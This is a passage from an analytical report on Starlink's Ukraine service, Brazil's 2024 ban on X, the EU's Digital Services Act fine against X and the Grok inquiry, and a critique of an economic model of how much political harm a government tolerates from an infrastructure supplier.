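On 15 October nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked Platte Moring, the Pentagon's independent inspector general, to investigate whether any officials had directed, approved or known in advance of the changes. Moring first suggested that they ask the Pentagon's policy office. According to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), that office told him the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force. Moring gave the senators the same answer on 27 October and declined to investigate, though his office may reconsider if new information appears.

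His reasoning is incomplete because a contract can show who was entitled to limit the service, but not who did. The Air Force and Space Force also oversee the SpaceX contract, so Moring was referring the senators to officials whose own conduct might be at issue.

Senators Shaheen and Coons wrote to Musk on 13 November. They asked SpaceX to preserve its contracts, network logs and communications about the restrictions, including messages on personal devices. They gave it until 30 November to confirm that it had done so and to say who had authorised each restriction. No reply from SpaceX appears to have become public. On 6 December Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, was still saying, "We don't know what the real answer is there." The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so SpaceX faced no automatic penalty for ignoring it.

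Himes's staff also asked several times for a briefing and received no substantive response. In his letter of 20 November, Himes warned that he would find it hard to keep supporting funding for the government-owned satellites that SpaceX develops. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) describes one way to carry out the threat, called ring fencing. Congress would use the annual intelligence authorisation act to withhold money for a project until SpaceX or the administration met certain conditions. Congress had imposed no such restriction by 21 November, and Himes may not have enough support to pass one.

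The threat could also delay the satellites that would give the government more control than it has over the service in Ukraine. But Himes wrote to the director of national intelligence that his committee could not fund government systems "that the government will not fully control". A delay would be worthwhile if it led to a contract that clearly barred SpaceX from changing the service on its own. The Silicon Valley members proposed putting pressure on a different part of the company, questioning whether SpaceX should receive more than $700 million in federal money for broadband in underserved areas.

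Republicans have also become concerned. On 6 December Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania called on Congress to question Musk and Hegseth together, which would make it harder for each to blame the other. Himes is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January, and a committee majority can issue subpoenas. After the midterm elections, Congress may therefore have a better chance of obtaining the records than it had through two months of letters. SpaceX could still challenge a subpoena in court, and the administration could try to keep its own messages secret.

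### Replacements for Starlink

Ukraine's nearest alternative to Starlink is Eutelsat, a French company with about 650 satellites in low orbit, roughly a fifteenth of Starlink's number. The number matters because each satellite passes overhead quickly and the users below share its capacity. Eutelsat could provide backup links for headquarters, hospitals or government offices, but it is unlikely to replace Starlink across a whole army. Interceptors also need terminals light enough to carry and a link that works at high speed.

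The European Union is planning its own constellation, IRIS². When the European Commission signed the contract in December 2024, it planned for about 290 satellites and full service around 2030. Even on that schedule, IRIS² would arrive too late for the present dispute and have far fewer satellites than Starlink has now. It could still protect the most important government communications if Europe reserved capacity for them. After the October restrictions, Ukraine's defence ministry also began exploring a nationally controlled satellite communications system with the Finnish companies Iceye and Nokia, according to the Associated Press.

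Republican congressman Mike Turner expects a vigorous debate about whether the Pentagon should have its own satellite system, but he has given no plan or date. Owning the system would settle some of the questions about control that the contract for Ukraine's service has left open. The Pentagon would still depend on SpaceX, which develops the government-owned Starshield satellites and dominates the launch business.

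A Pentagon-owned system would also do little for Ukraine if the October order did come from the White House. Turner says nobody should have a switch "that's not the president of the United States". Pentagon ownership would prevent Musk from cutting off an ally against Washington's wishes, but leave Ukraine just as exposed to a president who wanted to put pressure on it. To protect itself against both, Ukraine needs a second supplier outside American control, even if that supplier can carry only its most urgent traffic.

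## Brazil's Supreme Court and the European Commission against X

Brazil and the European Union had legal power over X because it did business on their territory, whereas Ukraine had no such power over SpaceX. In 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked X nationwide, and the company obeyed his orders within six weeks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took two years to reach its first decision against X and was still waiting for full compliance a year later.

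### The ban in Brazil

The dispute grew out of criminal inquiries that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes led into disinformation and threats against Brazil's institutions. The inquiries became more urgent after 8 January 2023, when supporters of defeated president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the court. Moraes ordered X to block accounts that he linked to the disinformation and threats. On 6 April 2024 Musk announced that X would lift the blocks. The next day Moraes placed him under investigation and set a fine of R$100,000 (about $20,000) a day for each account X restored.

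In August X refused further orders. It closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, but kept the service running. A foreign company operating in Brazil must have a representative who can receive court orders, and on 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. When X did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the platform until it named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines. More than 20 million people lost access, and anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, risked a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day.

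Moraes had also frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure payment of X's fines. As an internet provider, Starlink had to block X too, but on 1 September it told the telecoms regulator, Anatel, that it would not do so until the court released its money. Anatel could have sought to withdraw Starlink's licence, and on 3 September the company gave in, still calling the freeze illegal. Its refusal had lasted about two days. *From Economic to Political Power* (Khomyanin and Prüfer, 2026), which builds a formal model around the dispute, describes this use of Starlink to get round the ban as a rare case of private defiance of a country's highest court. Starlink had roughly 250,000 customers in Brazil, so it could keep X open to only a small fraction of the platform's users.

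On 13 September Moraes had R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) transferred from the two companies' bank accounts to the state, then unfroze the accounts. Five days later a change of servers made X reachable again for many Brazilians, which X called inadvertent. Moraes responded with a fine of R$5 million (about $920,000) a day. On 20 September X named a representative, and its lawyers told the court that it was blocking the user accounts. The fines totalled R$28.6 million (about $5.2 million). Moraes let X return on 8 October, 39 days after he had ordered the ban.

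### Starlink's liability and the power of one judge

X had closed its office in Brazil and had too little money there to cover its fines. Moraes reasoned that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" under Musk's command, so one could be made to pay the other's debts. About R$11 million, or 60 per cent, of the money he seized on 13 September came from Starlink.

Starlink objected that the judge had acted in secret and without hearing it first. The Civil Code also poses a difficulty, since it lets Brazilian courts disregard a company's separate legal identity if someone has abused it, for instance by mixing the assets of different companies, but not merely because companies belong to the same economic group. Many of SpaceX's investors in 2024 owned no part of X and had no say in how it treated the court. However, X had made itself almost impossible to fine by leaving Brazil while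 continuing to serve users there. If the court could have reached only X's own accounts, it would have had little left to use except the ban.

The free-speech objections concern the orders themselves. Moraes ordered X to block whole accounts, including a sitting senator's, which stopped lawful posts as well as unlawful ones. Many of his orders were sealed, so the public could not judge whether the posts broke the law. The ban then cut off millions of users who had done nothing wrong. X had complied with removal orders in India and Turkey, which weakens Musk's claim to be defending a principle, but his inconsistency does not answer the objection to sealed orders.

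Moraes also held an unusual amount of power. The Supreme Court had opened the first of these inquiries in 2019 without a request from prosecutors, and its subjects included threats against the court's justices. Moraes therefore directed the investigation, ruled on the resulting orders and belonged to the group of alleged victims. On 2 September, a panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the ban, though Luiz Fux had reservations about penalising people who were not parties to the case. This review makes it harder to call the ban one man's decision, but it came three days after the ban began.

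### What the EU accused X of

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, imposes its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. These duties applied to X from 28 August 2023. The case that led to the fine concerned three of them, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out at length.

Platforms may not design their pages in ways that deceive users. On Twitter, a blue checkmark meant that staff had verified who was behind an account, but X sold it to subscribers while still calling their accounts "verified". Large platforms must also keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. The Commission found X's archive neither properly searchable nor reliable. Large platforms must also give qualified researchers access to publicly visible data without undue delay. X had charged researchers for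 data, limited how much they could obtain and forbidden them to collect it by automated means.

These duties matter for democratic checks because journalists, researchers and regulators need the information to find out who is paying for political messages or running a network of fake accounts. None of the duties requires X to remove a post.

The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. X's lawyers asked for more documents and more time, and the Commission extended the deadline for their reply from 9 August to 26 September. The Commission then took another fourteen months to reach its decision. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its arguments, and the Commission replied that it was still examining them. X's requests therefore account for about seven weeks of a two-year case, and the Commission's own work took up most of the rest.

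### A fine for a "single economic unit"

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million (about $140 million), the first fine under the DSA. The total included €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers. The Commission imposed the fine jointly on X's Irish subsidiary, two American parent companies and Musk personally, so any of them can be made to pay the full sum.

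Like Brazil's Supreme Court, the Commission treated legally separate parties as one. It borrowed the idea from competition law, where companies under common control can count as a single economic unit. This also affects the maximum fine, because the DSA caps the fine for each breach at 6 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission decided to count the turnover of everything Musk controls. It asked X for that figure, but X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings, the platform's immediate parent.

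The Commission did not use the larger figure to justify a larger fine. The cap of 6 per cent of turnover applies to each fine separately, but the three fines together came to less than 6 per cent of X Holdings' own turnover. The total was therefore less than a third of what the Commission could have imposed based on X Holdings' revenue alone. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described it as lower than expected. The Commission said it was lenient because the law was new and this was its first such decision. It may also have wanted to avoid a worse quarrel with Washington, but the decision contains no evidence either way.

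### The position in late 2026

X had to pay within three months or, if it appealed, provide a bank guarantee or a provisional payment. The Commission did not specify in its later announcements which X did. Musk closed the Commission's advertising account on X, but this had little effect because the Commission had stopped buying advertisements there two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

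X then began to cooperate. It submitted proposals on the checkmarks by the deadline, according to press reports cited in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan for the other two breaches, which includes a better archive, free data for eligible researchers and an end to the contractual ban on automated collection. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit. The national regulators who advise the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X's promises are substantial, but the audit, due in 2027, will be the first real test of whether researchers get their data.

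The companies and Musk have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. A notice published by EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight grounds from X.AI Holdings, the upper of the two American parents. One of the stronger is its claim that the Commission never sent it the objections before fining it. The preliminary findings of July 2024 went to the Irish subsidiary, X Holdings and Musk, and X.AI Holdings acquired the platform only in 2025. It also objects to being fined for a period before it existed. These arguments resemble Starlink's in Brazil, although X.AI Holdings, unlike Starlink, owned the platform.

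If the court accepts them, X's fine could still stand, since the total is within the cap even when the cap is based on X Holdings' turnover. The ruling matters more for future cases, because a cap of 6 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue would be about $1.1 billion. The General Court has already rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon to their classification as very large platforms, according to EU Law Analysis (2025), but those cases did not settle who can be fined.

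### Grok and the unfinished investigations

In January 2026 the Commission opened an inquiry into Grok after users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children, and the resulting images spread on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

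The DSA obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok, although Grok was built into the platform. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Vergnolle argues that X had to cover Grok whether it is part of X or a related system. Combined ownership created a gap in supervision because the company that added Grok to its platform also left it out of the reports meant to inform regulators about the platform's risks.

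By 3 December 2026 the Commission had still not decided the case. Parts of the 2023 investigation, including X's handling of illegal content, were also still open when it imposed the first fine. Geese (2025), a Green member of the European Parliament, complained in *€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal* that the Commission had left X's algorithms untouched. Geese regards them as the main means of manipulation. Measuring how far they influence voters requires experiments, and a fine over checkmarks and archives could not settle that question.

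### Washington's retaliation

American officials called the fine censorship. The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the decision and published it on 28 January 2026, before the EU did (Jahangir and Hendrix, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*, 2026). The committee put the fine at nearly 6 per cent of X's global revenue and described it as punishment for "defending free speech", according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). Daphne Keller, an American expert on platform law, disagreed. She wrote in *The EU's Fine Against X is Not About Speech or 'Censorship'* (2025) that the Commission was enforcing "some normal, boring requirements of its law". She is right about the three breaches, but critics of the DSA have a stronger case on the open inquiry into illegal content, which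 raises harder questions about speech.

The US Trade Representative also threatened trade measures on 16 December 2025, eleven days after the fine. He warned that European service companies could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept rules he considered discriminatory, and named SAP, Spotify and DHL among the possible targets. A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, and included Imran Ahmed, head of the organisation that later produced the Grok estimate. Breton had already left office, so the ban could not change his decisions, but it showed serving officials and researchers that they might be barred from the United States for similar work.

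The United States treated Brazil more harshly, but only in 2025, long after X had returned. In July the State Department revoked Moraes's visa, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him under a law aimed at human rights abusers and corrupt officials. President Donald Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, citing the prosecution of Bolsonaro for plotting a coup and the orders against American platforms. The court still convicted Bolsonaro in September. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

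On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the EU court case on the side of X and Musk. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of reaching American companies outside its jurisdiction and ignoring the legal separation between a company and its shareholders. The first complaint overlooks the Irish subsidiary, which runs X in the EU. The second is serious, and X.AI Holdings makes it too. The department also objects that the Commission drew in unrelated companies owned by Musk, but neither SpaceX nor Tesla was fined, and they were relevant only to the cap on the fine.

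The intervention was the department's second for a Musk company in three months, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. In July it had sought to join a lawsuit on xAI's side over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. A Commission spokesman said he expected no effect on tariff talks with Washington. Researchers have asked to join the European case on the Commission's side, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *CITR Members Intervene in DSA Court Case to uphold Data Access*.

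### Why X gave way faster in Brazil

| | Brazil | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Required of X | Block accounts, name a representative, pay fines | Change the checkmarks, advertising archive and researcher access |
| Time from ban or decision to compliance | 39 days | At least 13 months on the accepted plan |
| Fines | About $5.2 million | About $140 million |
| Other pressure on X | National ban, freeze on Starlink's accounts | Threat of daily penalties |
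| Musk's use of another layer | Starlink refused to block X for about two days | None publicly known |
| American government action | No sanctions until 2025 | Visa bans, trade threats and support in court |

The size of the fines does not explain the difference. At the price of SpaceX's share offering, the shares Musk had already earned were worth about $640 billion. For someone with a million dollars, proportionate fines would be about $8 in Brazil and $220 in the EU. Musk was less wealthy in 2024, but the Brazilian fines were trivial to him even then.

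The ban is a better explanation for X's decision to name a representative. X was losing its audience in one of its largest markets, and its rival Bluesky gained more than two million users within days. The order of events supports this explanation, because Moraes had unfrozen the companies' accounts a week before X named its representative, while the ban was still in force. But only the day before X did so, Moraes had imposed the new fine of R$5 million a day and made Starlink jointly liable for it, so the pressure on Starlink may have contributed.

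Starlink's change of course is easier to attribute to its frozen money and the risk to its licence than to the ban on X, which cost it little directly. The court had more leverage across layers than Musk did, because he could offer only a small number of people a way round the ban, while Brazil could stop Starlink from doing business in the country. A country whose army or hospitals depended on Starlink might not have dared to put the company under such pressure.

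The Commission could not have acted as Moraes did. Under the DSA, a national court can temporarily restrict access to a platform only if a serious breach continues and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, which misleading checkmarks do not. The changes required of X also differed, since it could block an account in minutes but needed longer to rebuild an archive and a system for vetting researchers. The EU was therefore slower partly because of the kind of case it brought and partly because its legislators had limited the regulator's powers. Those limits protect platforms from the haste that Moraes's critics object to.

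American pressure may also have slowed the Commission, but a comparison with TikTok suggests that it was not the main cause of the delay. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, then under Chinese ownership, in February 2024. It closed the part about TikTok's advertising archive on the day it fined X, accepting binding promises instead of imposing a penalty. That took almost 22 months, compared with nearly 24 for X. The visa bans cannot have delayed the fine, which came before them, and the intervention in court cannot have delayed the action plan, which X had already agreed to.

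Two cases cannot show whether X would have kept resisting in Brazil with Washington's backing, or whether the ban would have worked without the pressure on Starlink. The Grok inquiry could help separate some of these influences. The American government already supports Musk, and because the inquiry concerns child sexual abuse, the Commission might be able to use the DSA's power to restrict access if the breach continued. If the Commission threatened a restriction and X complied quickly, the ban would look like the decisive factor in Brazil too. If the Commission had the evidence for a restriction but did not pursue one, American pressure would become a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two cases.

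## A formal model of when a government gives in to its supplier

Brazil could pressure Starlink because it depended so little on the company. Khomyanin and Prüfer, two economists at Tilburg University, built a model of when a government with more to lose would give in. In the model, a firm supplies infrastructure that voters want, but its owner also pursues a political goal that harms the country. The government decides how much harm to accept to keep the service.

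According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state could turn a smaller partner's dependence on its trade into political power. Khomyanin and Prüfer's model applies this idea to a private owner instead of a large state and calculates the limit of the owner's power.

### The symbols

One government and one firm supply a service, such as internet access, to a population whose total demand is D. With D = 1, every quantity is a share of the population. The government's investment serves a share I_G, the firm's serves I_F, and together they serve I.

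Serving a share I_G of customers costs the government I_G², so each additional customer costs more than the one before. Serving a share I_F costs the firm τI_F², where τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1 and measures the firm's efficiency. If τ = 0.5, the firm serves the same share at half the government's cost.

Electoral pressure, γ (gamma), is also between 0 and 1, and is high in democracies and low in autocracies. The political damage from leaving people without service is γ(D − I). X is the owner's political activity, such as running a platform that spreads falsehoods. The weight the government gives to the harm from X is ρ (rho), so the government's loss from X is ρX. The units are arbitrary and do not stand for money.

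### The five games

Game 1 has no firm and no elections. The government serves half the population, because connecting each additional customer would cost more than the connection is worth.

Game 2 adds voters. The government now also wants to avoid political damage, so it serves (1 + γ)/2 of the population. With γ = 0.6, its target is 0.8. Leaving the remaining fifth unserved causes it 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in political damage.

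In Game 3 the government hires the firm. They divide the work so that serving one more customer would cost each of them the same. With τ = 0.5, the firm supplies 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, and the government 0.27. The government has to build its part before it knows whether the firm will deliver, which later makes hold-up possible.

In Game 4, the owner has a political motive. He can launch X, and the government can ban it. A threat to withdraw the service after a ban would not be credible, because the firm would still earn more by delivering what it promised. The government would therefore ban X if he launched it, so he doesn't. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change this outcome. The threat isn't credible in the last round, so it isn't credible in the round before, and so on back to the first.

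Game 5 has no known last round, so the firm can build a reputation. Whenever the government bans X, the firm supplies nothing for one round, then resumes supply. If it failed to punish a ban, the government would stop believing the threat, build everything itself and ban X for good. The firm therefore weighs the one round's profit it loses by punishing, 0.14 in the example, against all the future profit and influence it would lose by not punishing. If X is worth 0.2 per round to the owner after costs, he will carry out the threat as long as he values the next round at least 29 per cent as much as the present one.

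With γ = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the outcomes are:

| Situation | Government supplies | Firm supplies | Without service | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone (Game 2) | 0.80 | – | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Firm supplies, no X (Games 3 and 4) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Firm supplies, X tolerated (Game 5) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.32 − ρX |
| X banned, firm withdraws (Game 5) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.24 |

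### How much harm the government accepts

If the firm withdraws, the share of people without service rises from 0.20 to 0.73, and political damage rises from 0.12 to 0.44. The government also loses the 0.53 of service itself, but saves the 0.28 it would have paid the firm. Its net loss is 0.53 + 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.57, so it tolerates X if the harm is no greater than that. In general, the condition is

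ρX ≤ (1 + γ)² / 2(1 + τ)².

Khomyanin and Prüfer call the right-hand side the firm's economic power, which sets the upper limit on its political power. This limit rises with electoral pressure and with the firm's efficiency. In the example, it would rise from 0.57 to 1.06 if the firm could do the job at a tenth of the government's cost.

An appendix to the paper mistakenly gives half the correct value for this limit, 0.28 instead of 0.57 in the example. A government that hires the firm and tolerates X gets 0.32 − ρX, while a government without the firm gets 0.04, so 0.28 is the harm above which the government would have been better off never hiring the firm. It still tolerates harm up to 0.57 because, by the time it considers a ban, it has built only 0.27 of the service.

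A government that saw this coming could refuse the next contract and build all 0.8 itself. The paper's proof doesn't account for that option because it covers only what the government does after the firm departs from the agreed pattern. The lower limit is therefore the better estimate for a service that a government can replace within one round. The higher limit is more realistic for a satellite network, which takes many years to replace.

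*From Economic Power to Political Power* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, advised governments to keep public back-up capacity. In the example, more public capacity would also save the government money. The price it pays the firm rises with the amount it buys, so if the government and the firm each supplied 0.4, the government would spend 0.32 in total instead of 0.36. The harm it would accept under threat would fall from 0.57 to 0.48. The model's own division minimises the combined costs of the government and the firm rather than the government's spending alone.

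### How tolerated harm weakens democracy

The five games treat γ as fixed. In the dynamic version, γ stands for democratic quality in general as well as electoral pressure, and it falls in every round in which X operates. The loss per round is γ(1 − γ), so the new value of γ is the square of the old one. A country that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and then 0.19 over four such rounds. One that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.13 after two.

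The loss is greatest at γ = 0.5, where it is 0.25 per round, compared with 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning is that strong institutions absorb much of the damage, while an autocracy has little democracy left to lose. That is plausible, but the finding that countries of middling quality erode fastest is an assumption built into the formula. Khomyanin and Prüfer support it with studies in which such countries were more prone to instability and civil war, but those studies do not show that platforms do more damage there. The formula also implies no erosion at γ = 1, although the paper describes full democracies declining from that point. Since a round has no set length, the model does not distinguish a collapse over five years from one over fifty.

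In Game 5, accountable governments were easier to coerce because they feared angry voters, while in the dynamic version a government becomes more tolerant of X as it becomes less accountable. Both results can hold because γ affects both sides of the condition. A government under less electoral pressure is readier to ban X in that it has less to fear from losing the service, but it also has less reason to do so because it cares less about harm to the public. Game 5 leaves out the second effect by holding ρ constant.

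The result depends on which falls faster, the value of the service or the weight the government gives to the harm. The next table compares three invented rules for that weight, with τ fixed at 0.5.

| γ | Value of the service | Harm = 0.4 + 0.1γ | Harm = 0.85γ | Harm = γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.49, tolerates X | 0.77, tolerates X | 0.90, bans X |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.46, tolerates X | 0.51, tolerates X | 0.60, bans X |
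| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.43, bans X | 0.26, tolerates X | 0.30, tolerates X |

When the harm is 0.4 + 0.1γ, the government's concern falls only slightly as democracy weakens. The government bans X once γ drops below about 0.41, and the erosion stops. This is the paper's critical level, where the value of the service equals the harm. Because γ falls in jumps, it can end up well below this level before the government acts. A country starting at 0.9, for example, reaches 0.43, just above the critical level, and then drops to 0.19 before the ban.

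With a harm of 0.85γ, the government never bans X. The gap between the value of the service and the harm widens from about 0.04 to 0.12 as γ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so each round of erosion makes a ban less likely. This is the self-reinforcing spiral that the paper warns about. It occurs only if concern about the harm falls faster than the value of the service does, and the paper estimates neither rate.

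If the harm equals γ, the critical level is 0.5. A country above that level bans X and stays where it is, while one below it tolerates X and slides towards zero. A recession or a corrupt government that pushed a country from 0.55 to 0.45 could start a decline that continued after the original trouble had passed. This case best fits the fear of a point of no return, but the paper rules it out by assuming that even a full democracy tolerates X at first.

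### Public media and civil society

Khomyanin and Prüfer study two remedies. The first is public media, which compete with X for attention and provide reliable information. Spending M on them, with effectiveness θ (theta), adds θM to democratic quality each round. If θM is 0.09, it exactly offsets the erosion when γ is 0.1 or 0.9. A country above 0.9 recovers, while one between the two levels declines to 0.1.

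The paper presents the lower level as the point where public media stabilise democracy, but a country at 0.1 is close to autocracy, and the stable level can never exceed 0.5 under these equations. The upper level is more useful for policy because a given budget is no longer enough below it. To stop the decline, public media have to add 0.09 a round at γ = 0.9, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.25 at 0.5, so early action is cheaper. Adding more than 0.25 would lead to recovery from any starting point, although the paper treats 0.25 as an upper limit for stabilisation.

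The case for governments funding public media is weaker than the paper suggests. It concludes that patient governments will invest more, because a stronger democracy reduces the future cost of X. But in the model, a stronger democracy makes a government give more weight to the harm, which raises that cost. A government that considers only its own payoff may therefore prefer to let public media weaken. The paper also cites the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, which found that countries with strong public media tend to have healthier democracies. The causation could run the other way, since healthy democracies may be more willing to fund independent journalism.

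In *Market Power Is Power*, Gratton and Lee (2026) model a firm that makes a technological investment it cannot undo. Afterwards, regulation that voters would once have supported may no longer be in their interest, so the firm does not need to threaten, lobby or persuade anyone. Gratton and Lee propose committing in advance, through supermajority rules and independent oversight of industry standards, so that remedies rely less on the goodwill of the current government.

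Khomyanin and Prüfer's second remedy is for civil society groups to organise boycotts, protests and lawsuits until the owner loses more from X than it gains. Government support strengthens these groups each round, but repression weakens them, and repression grows as democracy declines. Suppose support adds 0.5 to their strength each round, repression removes 1 − γ, and the owner drops X when their strength reaches 0.8. If support begins at γ = 0.9, their strength rises to 0.40, 0.71 and then 0.87, and the owner drops X. By then γ has fallen to 0.43. If support begins at γ = 0.6, their strength reaches only 0.10 before repression reduces it to zero.

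The paper's real examples fit this account unevenly. In 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined an advertising boycott of Facebook, and its shares fell by 8 per cent. Facebook then agreed to policy discussions, which is far less than shutting down a harmful activity. The paper's examples of civil society being crushed are Tunisia and Nicaragua, where governments closed or suspended organisations. Both cases show that governments can repress groups faster than the groups can organise, but a platform may have played no part in either.

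### Testing the assumptions

The model has a single supplier, whose leverage depends heavily on how many people it serves. In the example, the government loses 1.07 for each unit of service the firm withdraws. If the firm served 1 per cent of the population instead of 53 per cent, at the same price, it could make the government accept harm of only about 0.01.

Starlink's position in Brazil is much closer to the smaller figure. It had 936,800 fixed broadband lines there in August 2026, according to Otero's *Starlink no Brasil* (2026), or about one for every 226 inhabitants. That put it ahead of the broadband business of TIM, a large telephone company, but Otero still calls Starlink a niche provider in that market. It now sells more connections in São Paulo than in the Amazon, according to The Brazilian Report's *Starlink is no longer simply Brazil's internet of last resort* (2026). Customers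 in a large city can usually find another provider.

Starlink is harder to replace in some places than national averages suggest. Khomyanin and Prüfer note that only 11 per cent of people in the Amazon region have good connectivity, and that a shutdown would be catastrophic for some remote and indigenous communities. It would also disrupt government operations there. The model treats all customers as interchangeable, so it cannot represent a supplier that matters little to most voters but a great deal to an army outpost or a clinic.

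Khomyanin and Prüfer's model also assumes that political damage starts with the first person to lose service. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), which models coercion between countries, assumes no political pressure until the shortage exceeds the share of supply that the public is prepared to lose. If Brazilians were willing to lose a tenth of their supply rather than give in, a supplier with 1 per cent would have no leverage, and a firm with two-thirds, as in the example, would keep about 85 per cent of its leverage. In that paper's model, pressure on the coercer also reduces the concession it can extract, whereas Khomyanin and Prüfer count the supplier's losses only when they ask whether its threat is believable.

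The model does not allow for rivals entering the market, though they may. *"Starlink da Amazon" está chegando ao Brasil* (Bertonzin, 2026) reports that Brazil's telecoms regulator approved equipment for Amazon Leo, a competing satellite service, in August 2026. If one supplier withdrew, the government could switch to a second, provided the second had enough spare capacity. But governments also influence how many rivals exist. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022) shows that the usual expectations about competition can fail when a policymaker with their own interests mediates between the firms. An official who benefits from the dominant supplier may have little reason to license another.

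The government in the model also cannot seize the service. This is realistic for satellite networks in most countries. Brazil took money from Starlink's accounts, but it could not have operated the satellites. The 2025 version of the paper describes a similar problem with ports built by Chinese companies, which a host country could seize without having the staff or digital systems to run them. The supplier's home government may have stronger powers. The United States threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency procurement law, to compel Anthropic to supply its AI on government terms, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). If a state could keep half of the firm's service running, it would accept about half as much harm under threat.

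The model's least satisfactory assumption is that a single number, ρX, can capture the harm. This number combines harm to the public with harm to the government, and the two can differ. A platform that spreads falsehoods in favour of the ruling party hurts voters but helps the government, which would then tolerate X without any threat. A platform that exposes corruption does the reverse. The model also assumes that only X can erode democracy, so a ban on either platform would stop the erosion. Anyone who considers Moraes's account-blocking orders excessive would reject that assumption, since a ban can itself weaken a free press.

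Finally, the model represents government as a single actor, although a democracy has several branches. Khomyanin and Prüfer acknowledge that their government represents the executive, whereas a court confronted Musk in Brazil. They reply that courts apply laws made by elected legislators. But the separation between courts and the executive may matter more than they allow. Unelected judges have less reason to fear voters who have lost their internet connection, so an independent court can ban X even when ministers would rather give in. Judicial independence would then be a direct defence against hold-up, and a supplier would have more to gain from capturing the courts.

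### What the cases can show

Khomyanin and Prüfer list six conditions that make such confrontations more likely. The country is a working democracy, it is short of money or in a crisis, and the service relies on technology that the state cannot match. The owner is very rich, cares strongly about politics, and stays abroad with most of his assets. They find all six in Brazil. But the Brazilian dispute inspired the model, so the match shows only that they described the case they started from consistently.

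The outcome in Brazil fits the model less well. In Game 5 a ban leads the firm to withdraw its infrastructure, but Starlink stayed and complied. As the paper acknowledges, Musk never explicitly threatened to take Starlink out of the country. Starlink briefly refused to enforce the ban on X, which is a different kind of pressure from cutting off customers.

Their other cases had mixed outcomes. In Australia, Google threatened to block its search engine over a law requiring payment for news, then made deals with publishers, while Meta temporarily removed news from Facebook. OpenAI threatened to leave the European Union in 2023 over its planned AI law, but Khomyanin and Prüfer report that it backed down after officials refused to dilute the rules. In Gaza, Musk dropped a plan to connect aid organisations by satellite under pressure from the Israeli government. Older utilities provide clearer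 examples of hold-up. After a cyclone in the Indian state of Orissa, for example, the electricity company AES refused to make critical repairs because they would be unprofitable. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and AES wanted money or lighter regulation. Only Musk's disputes involve a supplier with a strong political motive, so the cases provide very little evidence on the new part of the model.

Public conflicts have a more basic flaw as evidence. If both sides in Game 5 know the numbers, they never fight. Either the government tolerates X, or the owner expects a ban and doesn't launch it. An open confrontation means somebody miscalculated or the model left something out. Successful coercion would look like a minister quietly dropping an investigation, which a list of famous disputes would miss. A fairer test would score many governments and suppliers on the six conditions before anyone knew the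 outcome, then compare how often regulators opened cases and how often they abandoned them.

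## How far X's feed, Grok and campaign money move voters

Khomyanin and Prüfer assume in their model that the government already knows how much political harm an owner's activities cause, but that harm is hard to measure in practice. Musk can reach American voters through X's feed, Grok's answers and campaign donations. Researchers have tested feeds and chatbots on thousands of people, but they can't rerun an election without his donations to see how the result would change.

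### Switching X's algorithm on and off

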